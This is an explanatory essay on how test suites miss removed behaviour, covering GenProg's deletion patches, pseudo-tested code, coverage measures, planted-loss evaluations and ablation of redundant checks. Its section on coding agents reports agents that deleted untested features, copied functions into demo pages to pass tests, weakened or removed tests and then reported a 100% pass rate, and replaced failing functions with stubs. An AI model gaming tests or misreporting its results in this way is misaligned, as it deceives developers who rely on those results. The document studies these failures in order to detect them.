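A compiler preserves a program's outputs, whereas an automatic repair tool only tries to make a set of tests pass. GenProg, the best-known early example, repairs C programs by evolutionary search. It makes many altered copies of a faulty program, scores each by the number of tests it passes, and creates further variants from the best. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in a standard benchmark.

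Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked these repairs and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105. (Some 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes of function and not bugs, but each still had a known right answer.)

Of the 414 reported patches, only 110 produced the right outputs on the tests they had supposedly passed. The others passed because the testing scripts checked too little. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of 78 scripts checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error. The scripts for the language PHP were themselves written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could register as a pass.

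The 110 remaining patches did actually pass their tests, but 104 of them were equivalent to a single deletion. They either removed a line or block or added a statement that exited a function or the program early. Qi and colleagues found similar results in two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They then wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, by deleting a statement, forcing a branch to go one way, or making a function return early.

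| Tool | Defects attempted | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects repaired correctly | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 105 | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Kali did at least as well as the other tools, so their more elaborate searches added nothing for these defects. Kali also produced three correct repairs, so deletion is sometimes the right fix.

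Patches from automatic repair tools that passed every test were usually still incorrect. In a typical case, a safety check contained a mistake, one test made it fire when it shouldn't, and no test checked that it fired when it should, so the program passed every test once the check was deleted. In libtiff, this removed a guard against integer overflow and brought back a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. In another program, it removed an overcautious guard against writing past the end of a buffer. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary work such as decompressing files, because the only test of the feature was the one that exposed its bug.

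The deletions may also have made the patches look good on another measure, maintainability. An earlier study found that people could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is less surprising given that most of the patches simply removed functionality.

To see whether better tests would help, the researchers repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and repeated every search that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to catch these, GenProg produced no patches.

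The stronger tests ruled out the bad deletions but did not lead to any repairs. One possible reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct repair. A later tool could in principle have produced correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches. Another is that the score gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a partly repaired program scored no better than the broken one.

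If a repair tool's only objective is to pass the tests, deleting an untested behaviour counts as much as a correct fix. The tools probably settled on deletions here because they were so easy to find. The same tests had been good enough for human developers, who knew what the features were for and wanted to keep them. Strengthening the tests should reduce the number of wrong repairs, but whether the tool produces correct ones instead depends on what it is able to write.

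### Coding agents that drop what nobody tests

Language models can write the repairs that GenProg could not, but in some settings they still delete a feature instead of fixing it. *Fixed or Deleted?* tested three of Anthropic's models, each on 125 attempts to repair a proposed code change. Working alone, Fable removed the feature in 44 attempts, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. When a checker told the agents which features they had removed, the counts fell to 0, 2 and 7. Unlike GenProg under stronger tests, the agents could then rewrite the code and keep the feature.

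Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) come closest to isolating the effect of the objective in *Building to the Test*. They asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library in a different web framework. In 6 of 18 runs, the agents had no access to the 222 tests that would score their work. In the other 12, they could run the tests as often as they liked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed.

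Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of those 11, the demonstration page that the tests ran against contained its own copy of some of the table's functions, and the library version was unused or missing. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests, built a proper library and passed 161, which supports the idea that using the tests made the difference.

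The Claude agent also dropped smaller habits, even when it still produced a library. In all three runs without the tests, it wrote the file needed to publish the library and 10 or 11 test files of its own. It wrote neither in its six runs with the tests. Three runs per setting is a small sample, and the instructions changed along with access to the tests. Still, the runs without the tests provide a reference version of the same agent on the same task, which few studies of coding agents can offer.

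Other measurements look for lost safeguards directly. *REFINE* (2026) had three models refactor code, or restructure it without changing what it does. Of 1,350 results, 5.2% failed an automatic check that exception handling, the code that deals with errors, was still in place. The most common failure was the loss of calls that stop or fail the program when a condition doesn't hold. These failures are warning signs, not confirmed losses, because a missing construct may have an adequate substitute. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 attempts by seven agent systems to repair security flaws. Neither the tests nor review by a language model was enough to detect them. Some of the 170 were newly introduced problems rather than omitted protections, so not all count as removals.

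An agent that can edit the tests it has to pass can make its objective easier by weakening or removing them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a strict comparison with a weaker condition. In another case, the agent failed several times at one scenario, then removed that test and reported that 100% of the tests had passed.

By contrast, *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026) found that models fixing real software bugs often kept code that the human developers had removed, and added a condition to bypass it. Of 86 new attempts that passed the original tests, 29 still contained that code. Keeping it is sometimes a legitimate alternative repair. Together with the deletions in *Fixed or Deleted?*, these results suggest that agents have no fixed preference for removing or keeping code, and that ordinary tests often pass either way.

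One remedy is to compare each patch with the developers' own. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) introduced PatchDiff, a tool that automatically writes tests on which the two patches behave differently. This requires a human patch. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) treats the existing code as the specification, and requires agents that speed it up to prove that its behaviour is unchanged. Such a proof rules out deletions like GenProg's, but it would not necessarily prevent the removal of a password wipe, since dead store elimination has also been proved correct.

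### What a million-line port lost

In May 2026, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that about 64 copies of the model worked at a time and finished in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun. The port passed Bun's entire test suite, with about 60,000 tests and over a million assertions on some platforms, and nobody skipped or deleted a test. It still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

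One of them closely resembles the deleted wipe. In Zig, an assertion (a statement that something must be true) runs whatever code it contains. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler leaves out of release builds, along with everything inside it. One assertion contained a call that registered a file for hot reloading, the feature that updates a page while a developer edits it. The call ran in debug builds, but the compiler removed it from release builds, which broke hot reloading for some projects.

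Another regression removed a safety margin in how Bun stores filenames. A placeholder value of 64 remained where the original code had allowed for much larger blocks of memory. This lowered the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

The agents had also tried something like GenProg's shortcut early in the port. When told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. Sumner stopped this by having the reviewing agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

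The port also added bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing outside a block of memory. The old builds for macOS and Linux had left these checks out, but Rust's release builds keep them. When the lower filename limit exposed an old mistake in the code, Bun stopped with an error instead of writing past the end of the block, as the old builds would have done.

The count of 19 covers only regressions found by July, before the first stable release. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) announced that release in *Bun 1.4* in August. By then the team had added 1,517 tests from Node.js to those that run on every change. Bun is meant to replace Node.js, so more of what users expect from Bun now has a test.

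## Coverage metrics and deletion tests: would the test suite notice a loss?

GenProg could delete safety checks because no test failed when they disappeared. A team can look for such gaps in its tests before it starts optimising. Coverage metrics measure how much of a system its tests exercise, and deletion tests check whether any test would fail if part of the system were missing. A suite can exercise most of a system and still pass when part of it is removed.

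### Running a check without depending on it

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. *Branch coverage* is the share of the possible outcomes of the program's decisions that the tests produce, so 100% requires every decision to come out both true and false. *State coverage* is the share of a system's possible situations that the tests put it in. For the hospital robot, a situation might combine its position, its speed and whether anyone is nearby.

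Suppose the robot's sign check looks like this:

```
def deliver(room):
    drive_to(map_position(room))
    if read_sign() != room:
        return "wrong door"
    return "delivered"
```

The first test gives the robot a correct map and checks that the answer is "delivered". It runs three of the four statements and one of the two branches. The robot reads the sign and compares it with the room number, but the test would also pass without the comparison. A second test gives the robot a map that is wrong by one door and checks only that the function finishes within a minute. Together the tests reach 100% statement and branch coverage, but both would still pass if an engineer deleted the comparison and the line beneath it. To catch that deletion, the suite needs a test that checks for the answer "wrong door".

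### Code that tests run but do not need

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, measured how common this is. They took 14 open-source projects written in Java, where programmers divide code into named blocks called methods. For each method that the tests ran, they removed the whole body and ran the tests again. If the method had to return a value, they tried two fixed ones, such as 0 and 1. They called a method *pseudo-tested* if tests ran it but none failed after the removal. In their example, a test adds 6 to a total of zero and checks that the result is even. Without the addition the total stays at zero, which is also even. (Kali made similar deletions to get tests to pass, whereas here the deletions are a way of judging the tests.)

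On average, 11% of methods were pseudo-tested in projects with unit tests, which each check a small piece of code. The average was 35% in projects with system tests, which run large parts of a program and often compare only the end result. Individual projects ranged from under 2% (Apache Commons Lang) to 71% (LittleProxy). Many evaluations of learned systems resemble system tests because they run the whole system and score the outcome, so the 35% average is probably more relevant to them.

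*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a new tool on 28,808 methods in 21 projects. It found that 2,540 methods (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. The highest share was in an image library, where 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods wrote metadata into medical images and no test checked the metadata. Projects with lower coverage tended to have a larger share of pseudo-tested methods (a correlation of −0.67), so coverage is some indication of how good a test suite is.

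One of their examples is the kind of safety check an optimiser might remove. Six tests ran a method that rejects calls with too few inputs, but all six supplied enough. Tests failed when a tool altered the check to reject valid calls, but every test passed when the researchers removed it. GenProg's deletions also passed because the tests were better at detecting broken behaviour than missing checks.

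### What a surviving deletion means

If no test fails after a deletion, the deleted code may have been important, useless, or a redundant check that another part was also performing at the time. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the lead developers of three projects, and the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. They dismissed methods that they considered trivial, that formatted debugging messages, that few people used, or that were automatically generated. They wanted better tests for core functions, methods that much other code relied on, and some input checks.

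Niedermayr and colleagues had classed input validation methods as low severity, reasoning that they do not significantly influence how a program runs. But the developers of one project, AuthZForce, wanted tests to specify their input checks as accurately as possible, however simple the code. Most safeguards, including checks that almost never fail, have little influence on how a program normally runs, so severity ratings based on normal running will tend to undervalue them.

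In another project, sat4j, 68 tests ran a method called "learn", and all of them passed without it. The lead developer considered this a serious gap in the tests, because the method contained important optimisations. The existing test problems gave the same answers with or without them, so the developer added a harder problem where the benefit showed. Someone who saw only the original test results might have deleted the method as unnecessary.

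Developers were more willing to accept improved tests than to write them. Vera-Pérez and colleagues sent improved tests to four projects, and all four merged them. They described the problem to three other teams without supplying tests, and one team changed its tests. The other two found the information relevant but had more urgent work.

### Deleting single statements

Deleting a whole method can make a test fail even when deleting some of its statements would not. In *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness*, Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024) therefore deleted individual statements as well as whole methods in 27 Java projects. They found 722 pseudo-tested statements, about 1.4% of those that the tests ran. Deleting only whole methods would have missed 350 of these, because they were inside methods whose removal made a test fail. Seven of the projects had no pseudo-tested methods, contrary to earlier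 suggestions that every project has some.

One of the 350 was a line that raises an error when a decoder receives badly encoded text. A test for this case gave the decoder bad text but only checked that any error was of the right type, so it passed when no error occurred. One extra line would make the test fail whenever the decoder accepts the bad text.

Maton and colleagues examined a sample of 119 pseudo-tested statements by hand. They set aside 27, of which 12 did jobs such as logging, 4 had a replacement value that happened to equal the original, and 11 were misclassified by their tool. Of the remaining 92, 70 had no assertion that checked their effect, and most of the others had a test that checked only part of the result or never triggered the relevant condition. A standard tool for planting small faults in Java programs would have missed many such cases. It produced only 82 faults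 for the 1,997 error-raising statements in these projects, though such statements often stop a program from continuing.

Stricter forms of coverage try to count only code whose effects a test checks. *Checked coverage*, for example, traces backwards from each assertion and counts the statements that influenced it. Another measure, which software testers confusingly also call state coverage, identifies outputs that no test checks. Its early implementations ran 70 times slower than the standard test runner, according to Maton and colleagues.

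Teams can ask a language model to write the missing tests, but these need a deletion test too. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), small faults were planted in recently changed code in three Python projects. The existing test suites caught 58.6% of them in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Tests written by a language model in a limited number of attempts caught between 41% and 72% of the faults those suites had missed. A better prompt may not help much. On 100 small Python classes, *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that the choice of model affected the share of faults caught about 3.9 times as much as the choice of prompt.

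The larger risk is that generated tests can require faulty behaviour, as a substantial fraction did in the regression study. If the hospital's team had generated tests from the tuned controller, some might have required the robot to drive round corners without stopping. Generating tests from the reference version, before any tuning, avoids this.

### Coverage for neural networks

Statement coverage is almost uninformative for an ordinary neural network, because the network performs the same arithmetic on every input and one test can run all the code. The 2017 paper *DeepXplore*, which introduced a tool for testing image classifiers and similar networks, proposed *neuron coverage* instead. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input pushes its activation above a chosen threshold. The hope was that rarely activated neurons would lead testers to rarely tested behaviour.

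In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage and found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. This made neuron coverage a poor target for building a test suite. It also has the same weakness as the robot's second test, because a test can activate a neuron without checking what the neuron contributes to the output.

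Researchers have since proposed many alternatives. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 papers. Some of the newer measures divide each neuron's range of activations during training into sections and count how many the tests reach. Others measure how far a test input's activations are from those seen in training, or count only the neurons that matter most to a decision. The review still lists the relationship between structural coverage and testers' goals as an open challenge.

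### Coverage for policies and agents

A *policy* is the rule that a reinforcement learning system uses to choose its next action. Testers can measure coverage outside the network, using the situations the policy meets and the actions it takes. Guo and colleagues describe a set of such measures from 2024. One splits the range of states seen in training into equal sections and reports the share that the tests visit, and another does the same for actions. A third counts combinations of state and action, and others record whether the tests reach the edges of each range. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) similarly divides each dimension of the environment into bins. It judges testing methods by the number of crashes and distinct crash types they find, as well as by coverage.

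For the hospital robot, a tester might divide the corridors into ten stretches and speed into three bands, and record whether a person is nearby. This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 situations. The simulated corridors contain no people, so the tests can reach at most 30 of them, and a state coverage of 50% would have alerted the tester to the missing people. But if the tester had not recorded whether a person was nearby, there would have been only 30 situations and the same tests could have scored 100%. Measures that take their ranges from training data would also miss the problem, because the robot met nobody in training.

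A larger grid soon becomes impractical. Ten dimensions with ten bins each make ten billion situations, so testers have to choose which dimensions matter. A test can also cover a situation without detecting a loss there. If the team adds simulated people but still counts only collisions, a robot that no longer pauses will pass whenever nobody is in its way. The suite also needs to record the behaviour itself, such as the robot's speed as it enters a corner.

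*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes coverage measures for language-model agents, including the share of available tools the tests use and the variety of paths the agent takes through a task. In the experiments, four models kept a 100% pass rate, so a test of pass rates detected no change. A statistical comparison of the agents' execution traces, which recorded features such as response length and the pattern of steps, detected differences with 86% power (the probability of detecting a difference when one exists). Bhardwaj planted no regressions, so the differences may not have been losses.

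### Planting losses in a model evaluation

Teams can also apply the deletion test to learned systems. A team makes several altered versions of the reference system, each lacking one behaviour. It can remove a behaviour by changing the instructions, training the behaviour away or disabling a tool. The team then runs the existing evaluation suite on every version and reports the share of deletions that lowered at least one score by more than its normal variation. It also runs the suite on several unaltered copies to measure how often the suite raises a false alarm.

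*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind on ten workflows in which several language-model agents share a job. In an airline customer service workflow, for example, one agent directs requests, another answers common questions and a third changes seats. A restriction forbids the question-answering agent from changing seats. Without it, the workflow can still answer most customers, so a suite that scores only completed tasks has little chance of detecting the loss.

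They planted 1,084 faults, one at a time. Some removed a restriction, a handoff between agents or an agent's instructions, and others redirected a tool or made it fail. They ran each test three times on the original and altered workflows and took the majority result. The best of three ordinary test suites detected 71.7% of the faults when any change in tool use, handoffs or blocked calls counted as detection, and 55.9% when only a forbidden tool call counted.

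The ordinary suites were worst at detecting removed restrictions, catching 19% to 28% of them. In this set-up, removing a restriction did not by itself make the forbidden tool available, so the restriction was a redundant check. A test could probably detect its loss only by provoking a forbidden call and checking for a record that it was blocked. The low figure is therefore better evidence that the suites miss lost backups than that they miss successful misuse. A fourth suite, which exercised every agent, tool, restriction and handoff, detected everything. However, it came from the same workflow description as the planted faults, and Kahani and Bagherzadeh treat its result as an upper bound.

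Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, planted behaviours in the model itself. Bloom, an Anthropic tool, takes a description of one behaviour, invents situations likely to bring it out, plays the user, and has a judge model score each conversation. The researchers used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten unusual habits, one at a time, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its normal counterpart. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten habits. The exception was self-promotion, which the transcripts showed was about as common in the normal model as in the altered one. Anyone planting losses should likewise confirm that each altered version really lacks the behaviour before attributing a miss to the suite.

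This was an easier task than detecting a silent removal, because the researchers added behaviours and specified which one Bloom should look for. The result also depended on which model simulated the user. When the added habit was growing steadily more enthusiastic, GPT-5 as the user produced a gap of about 1 point on the ten-point scale, while other models produced gaps of about 6. A team that replaces the model running its evaluations should therefore repeat the deletion tests.

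Neither experiment trained a habit such as abstention out of a model and then ran an established evaluation suite on it. Training the habit out would be closer to what an optimiser does, but it can cause other damage. An informal note from researchers at Arcadia Alignment, *your model organisms might be fried*, compares models trained to misbehave with the models they came from. Many of the trained models kept their scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge test, but became worse at following instructions. One used its reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100%. A developer of that model replied that the team had trained it in a format without reasoning, which probably explained the drop, and another reader thought much of the other evidence was weak.

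Even so, a suite's scores might fall because of such side effects, making it appear to have detected the planted loss. To guard against this, the team can train another copy as a control, using the same method and a similar amount of data that doesn't affect the behaviour. It then counts a loss as detected only if the altered version also scores worse than this control.

### Why 70% of planted losses is not 70% of losses

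Suppose a team lists 20 implicit behaviours of an office assistant, such as declining to answer when a document lacks the information, adding up a column twice, and asking before it deletes a file. The team makes 20 versions of the assistant, each missing a different behaviour, and its evaluation suite detects the loss in 14 of them, a detection rate of 70%. The six misses are the most useful result because they show which behaviours the next round of optimisation could remove without the suite detecting it.

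The 20 losses are the ones the team thought of, and the same people probably wrote many of the tests. A behaviour they thought to list is therefore more likely to be one they also thought to test. The 95% confidence interval for the suite's detection rate, about 48% to 85%, would be valid only if the 20 were a random sample of all the losses that could occur.

Let q be the share of future losses that resemble something on the list, and d the suite's unknown detection rate for the rest. The overall rate is then

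0.7q + d(1 − q).

If half of future losses resemble the list, this comes to 0.35 + 0.5d, which could be anything from 35% to 85%. If d is 10%, it would be 40%. The planted losses give no information about d, and planting more from the same list would not help. If the team writes tests for the six misses, its score on the list will rise to 100%, but d may not change.

Software testers have a partial answer to this objection in the *coupling effect*, the observation that tests that catch simple faults tend to catch complicated ones too. It is well established for faults in source code, but Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated it at scale for changes to an agent's prompts and tools. Even if it held there, it would apply only to complicated versions of faults the suite already catches, so a behaviour that no test exercises could still disappear unnoticed.

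Planted losses also tend to be complete, while real ones may be partial. An assistant that never declines to answer is easier to detect than one that now declines slightly less often. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a 10-percentage-point fall in a pass rate takes about 100 runs of each scenario, so a suite that runs each scenario only a few times may catch a complete loss but miss a partial one. Planting the same loss at several strengths would show how large it must be for the suite to detect it.

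The team can also estimate how many behaviours its list omits by asking an outsider to write a second list, perhaps from user complaints or usage logs. Suppose the outsider lists 15 behaviours and 10 of them are among the team's 20. If the two lists were independent, the team's list would contain about two-thirds of all the implicit behaviours, so the total would be about 30. The two lists together name 25, so about five would be missing from both. The true number missing is probably higher, because obvious behaviours tend to appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither.

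## Ablation: finding checks and backups by removing parts

Ablation removes parts of a system to show what its behaviour depends on, including backups that have no effect while the main part works. Deletion tests also remove things, but they are used to evaluate a test suite.

### Components, objectives and instructions

Removing a part shows what it does. If the hospital robot slows down near people, an engineer can switch off its distance sensor and see whether it still slows. This needs no retraining, and the engineer can switch the sensor back on.

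Removing a term from the objective and training again can show whether that term kept a behaviour in place. Suppose the robot's objective subtracts points for collisions. The engineer deletes that penalty, repeats the tuning from the same starting point, and checks whether the robot still slows near people. Because results vary with the random seed, the engineer needs several runs with the penalty and several without. If the slowing disappears only in the runs without the penalty, the penalty was maintaining it. If the slowing survives in both, something else may be maintaining it, or the runs may have been too short for it to disappear.

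Removing an instruction from a prompt shows which behaviours depended on it, and these may include some that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, an office assistant's prompt might include the line "cite the page for every figure". Without it, the assistant might also decline less often to give a figure that a document lacks, because looking for a page to cite had revealed that the figure was missing. This ablation is easy enough to repeat for each line of a prompt, as Anthropic has done with one of its products.

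If a tuned robot no longer slows near people, removing components from the reference version shows which part to restore. Removing terms from the objective then helps predict whether that part will survive the next round of tuning.

### Two checks that are each enough

The robot's first controller confirmed each destination from its map and from the sign on the door. Suppose either check is enough to prevent a wrong delivery. Removing one check changes nothing, because the other still works, but removing both makes deliveries fail. An engineer who removed one check at a time would conclude that the robot needed neither. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) describes the same mistake in genetics, where removing either of two redundant genes has no visible effect, "leading to the false conclusion that both elements are superfluous".

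Now suppose the tuning program deletes B. Normal scores stay the same because A still works, but removing A now makes the robot fail. An investigator can detect this loss of redundancy by removing each part in turn from both versions and listing the parts whose removal does more damage in the new one. This works even if the investigator doesn't know that B ever existed.

The rise matters because real checks sometimes fail. If the map is wrong in 1 delivery in 1,000 and the sign reader misses 1 in 1,000 of those errors, the reference version makes about 1 wrong delivery in a million, while the tuned version makes 1 in 1,000.

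The *Shapley value* summarises many removals in one number for each part. Game theorists use it to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. An investigator starts with every part disabled, restores the parts in some order, and records how much each one adds to performance when it returns. A part's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

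Here n is the number of parts, v(S) is the system's performance when only the parts in the set S work, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i.

Two checks, A and B, can be restored in two orders. In the reference version, whichever is restored first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 1/2. After the optimiser deletes B, A adds 1 in both orders, so A's value is 1 and B's is 0. In both versions, the values sum to the performance of the intact system.

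A value of 1/2 can mean that the two checks back each other up or that the robot needs both. If it needed both, whichever check returned second would add everything, so each would again have a value of 1/2. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, separate the two cases with an interaction measure. They take the value of the pair treated as a single part, then subtract the value each part has when the other is missing. A negative result means the parts overlap, and a positive one means they work only, or better, together.

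| | Either check is enough | Both checks are needed | B deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance without A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance without B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Performance without both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values of A and B | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Interaction | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 |

Removing parts one at a time detects only the loss of the last backup. If the robot had three checks that were each enough and optimisation deleted one, removing either of the other two alone would still be harmless. Each remaining check's Shapley value would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, but detecting that would require removing parts in combination.

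### Removing many parts at once

Eytan Ruppin's group at Tel Aviv University and its collaborators developed such methods on small neural networks, many of which controlled simulated animals. In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin first built a ten-neuron network with deliberate redundancy, so that they knew the right answer. Removing one neuron at a time failed to show the importance of three neurons that backed each other up. Correlating each neuron's activity with performance, another common method, gave a high rank to a neuron that had no effect.

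Their own method disabled many neurons at once. It gave each neuron a contribution, added up the contributions of those still working, and used a curve fitted to the data to predict performance from the total. After training on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, it identified the redundant neurons. Its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated with the network's actual performance at 0.998.

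They then applied it to three evolved controllers for agents that foraged and navigated. The correlations were all above 0.99 on 100 test combinations for each controller. The method also distinguished controllers that did the same job in different ways. Two of the agents used feedback from their motor neurons as a form of memory, and the method assigned those neurons substantial contributions. The third agent had a position sensor and didn't need this feedback. The method assigned its motor neurons contributions near zero.

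*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) made the method more rigorous by using Shapley values. *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin) applied it to agents that could eat only after standing still on food for an exact number of steps. Each controller had ten neurons, so the researchers could test every combination of neurons. The longer the agents had to count, the more evenly the work was spread across the neurons. Each controller also had 100 internal connections, which give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so the researchers estimated the connections' Shapley values from a sample.

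How much single removals miss depends on what the investigator measures. Deutscher and colleagues simulated yeast metabolism using a model of 619 genes. Single removals missed at least a third of the genes that contributed significantly to growth, but the essential genes they did find accounted for about 95% of the total contribution. When the simulation measured production of one substance, such as an amino acid, single removals sometimes found only 20% of the contributing genes, which accounted for 40% of the total contribution.

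Backups tend to have low Shapley values even when losing them would be serious. Suppose a system needs ten essential parts and at least one of A and B. When an investigator restores the twelve parts in random order, A makes a difference only if it comes after all ten essential parts and before B. That happens in 1 of every 132 orders, so A's value is about 0.008, compared with 0.098 for each essential part. If an optimiser deletes B, A becomes an eleventh essential part and its value rises twelvefold, to 0.091. A low value is therefore a poor reason to delete a safeguard. When a part's value rises sharply between versions, investigators have good reason to check whether a backup for it is missing.

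A part can also become critical even when no backup has been lost. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network of 19 neurons that played the video game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Removing one of its neurons had almost no effect, although the Shapley analysis ranked that neuron as the most important. Removing only the neuron's connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. The neuron selected "no action", and the self-connection kept its activity low. Without the self-connection, another input activated the neuron so strongly that the agent mostly did nothing. Removing that input as well restored the score.

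An engineer who finds that a robot has become more sensitive to the loss of A should therefore also remove parts in pairs. In the reference version, removing A and its backup together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the game-playing network, the self-connection had been restraining another part, so removing that part as well undid the damage from removing the self-connection.

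### Compensation in language models

Language models also seem to contain backups. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that when researchers disabled one component, later components changed what they contributed and partly compensated. An investigator who looked only at the final output would have underestimated the disabled component's contribution.

GPT-2 small, an early language model, provides a clear example. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) play a large part in producing that answer. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changed the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing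 all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing them separately.

Gong and colleagues also prove that standard measurements, which test one part at a time in the intact model, can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Their method therefore measures each head's effect twice, once with the main heads working and once with them disabled, and ranks the heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head chosen at random 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard method they ran on the intact model. When they instead disabled other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method was detecting backups for the main heads rather than general effects of damage.

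The same procedure could identify a backup that an optimiser had deleted. If removing A does more damage in the new version than in the reference version, the investigator disables A in the reference version and looks for parts that become important. The new version probably lacks one of them.

Researchers disagree about whether these components are on standby. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it has one. On their account, the compensating components counteract the main one all the time and have less to counteract when it is removed.

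To test this, they asked four open models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They reduced the signal from those neurons in steps until it was fully reversed, and measured how other components responded. The responses followed roughly straight lines, whereas a component on standby should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough, then switch on. Of 81 downstream components, 52 had a steady opposing response and 16 a steady reinforcing one. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the main signal.

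This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the cases they tested, though they covered only two tasks and chose the 81 components because their outputs were easy to interpret. The distinction may matter for silent removal, because a dormant backup doesn't affect the score, so optimisation is likely to remove it only through drift or displacement. A component that pulls against the right answer lowers the model's confidence in normal use, so an objective that rewards confidence could favour removing it, and the compensation would disappear too. Under either account, removing one component at a time can hide what it did.

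### Silencing a part or scrambling it

The size of an ablation's effect depends on how the investigator removes the part. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foraging agents, some with brains based on the wiring of a fruit fly and others with randomised wiring. Park then disturbed the interior connections, which neither start at a sensor nor end at a motor group. Setting all their weights to zero reduced the agents' fitness by 18 to 23%, while shuffling the same weights among them reduced it by 46 to 55%.

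This is probably because zeroed connections send no signal, whereas shuffled ones send wrong signals to parts that still respond to them. Park treats both figures as measures of sensitivity to disturbance, and they don't show that the task requires interior processing. Both kinds of removal are useful for studying a safeguard. Switching off the robot's sign reader shows what happens when the check is missing, and making it return random room numbers shows what happens when it malfunctions. A malfunction could be worse, since the robot might refuse to deliver to the right door.

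Even zeroing can send a misleading signal. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, with a neutral value of 4. Setting the neuron to 0 then signals "false" far more strongly than any real false statement would. Ahmad and colleagues measure this on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal signal, 0 is neutral and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. On that scale, zeroing this neuron gives −4 for a true statement, which reverses and exaggerates the signal, and +4 for a false one, which strengthens it.

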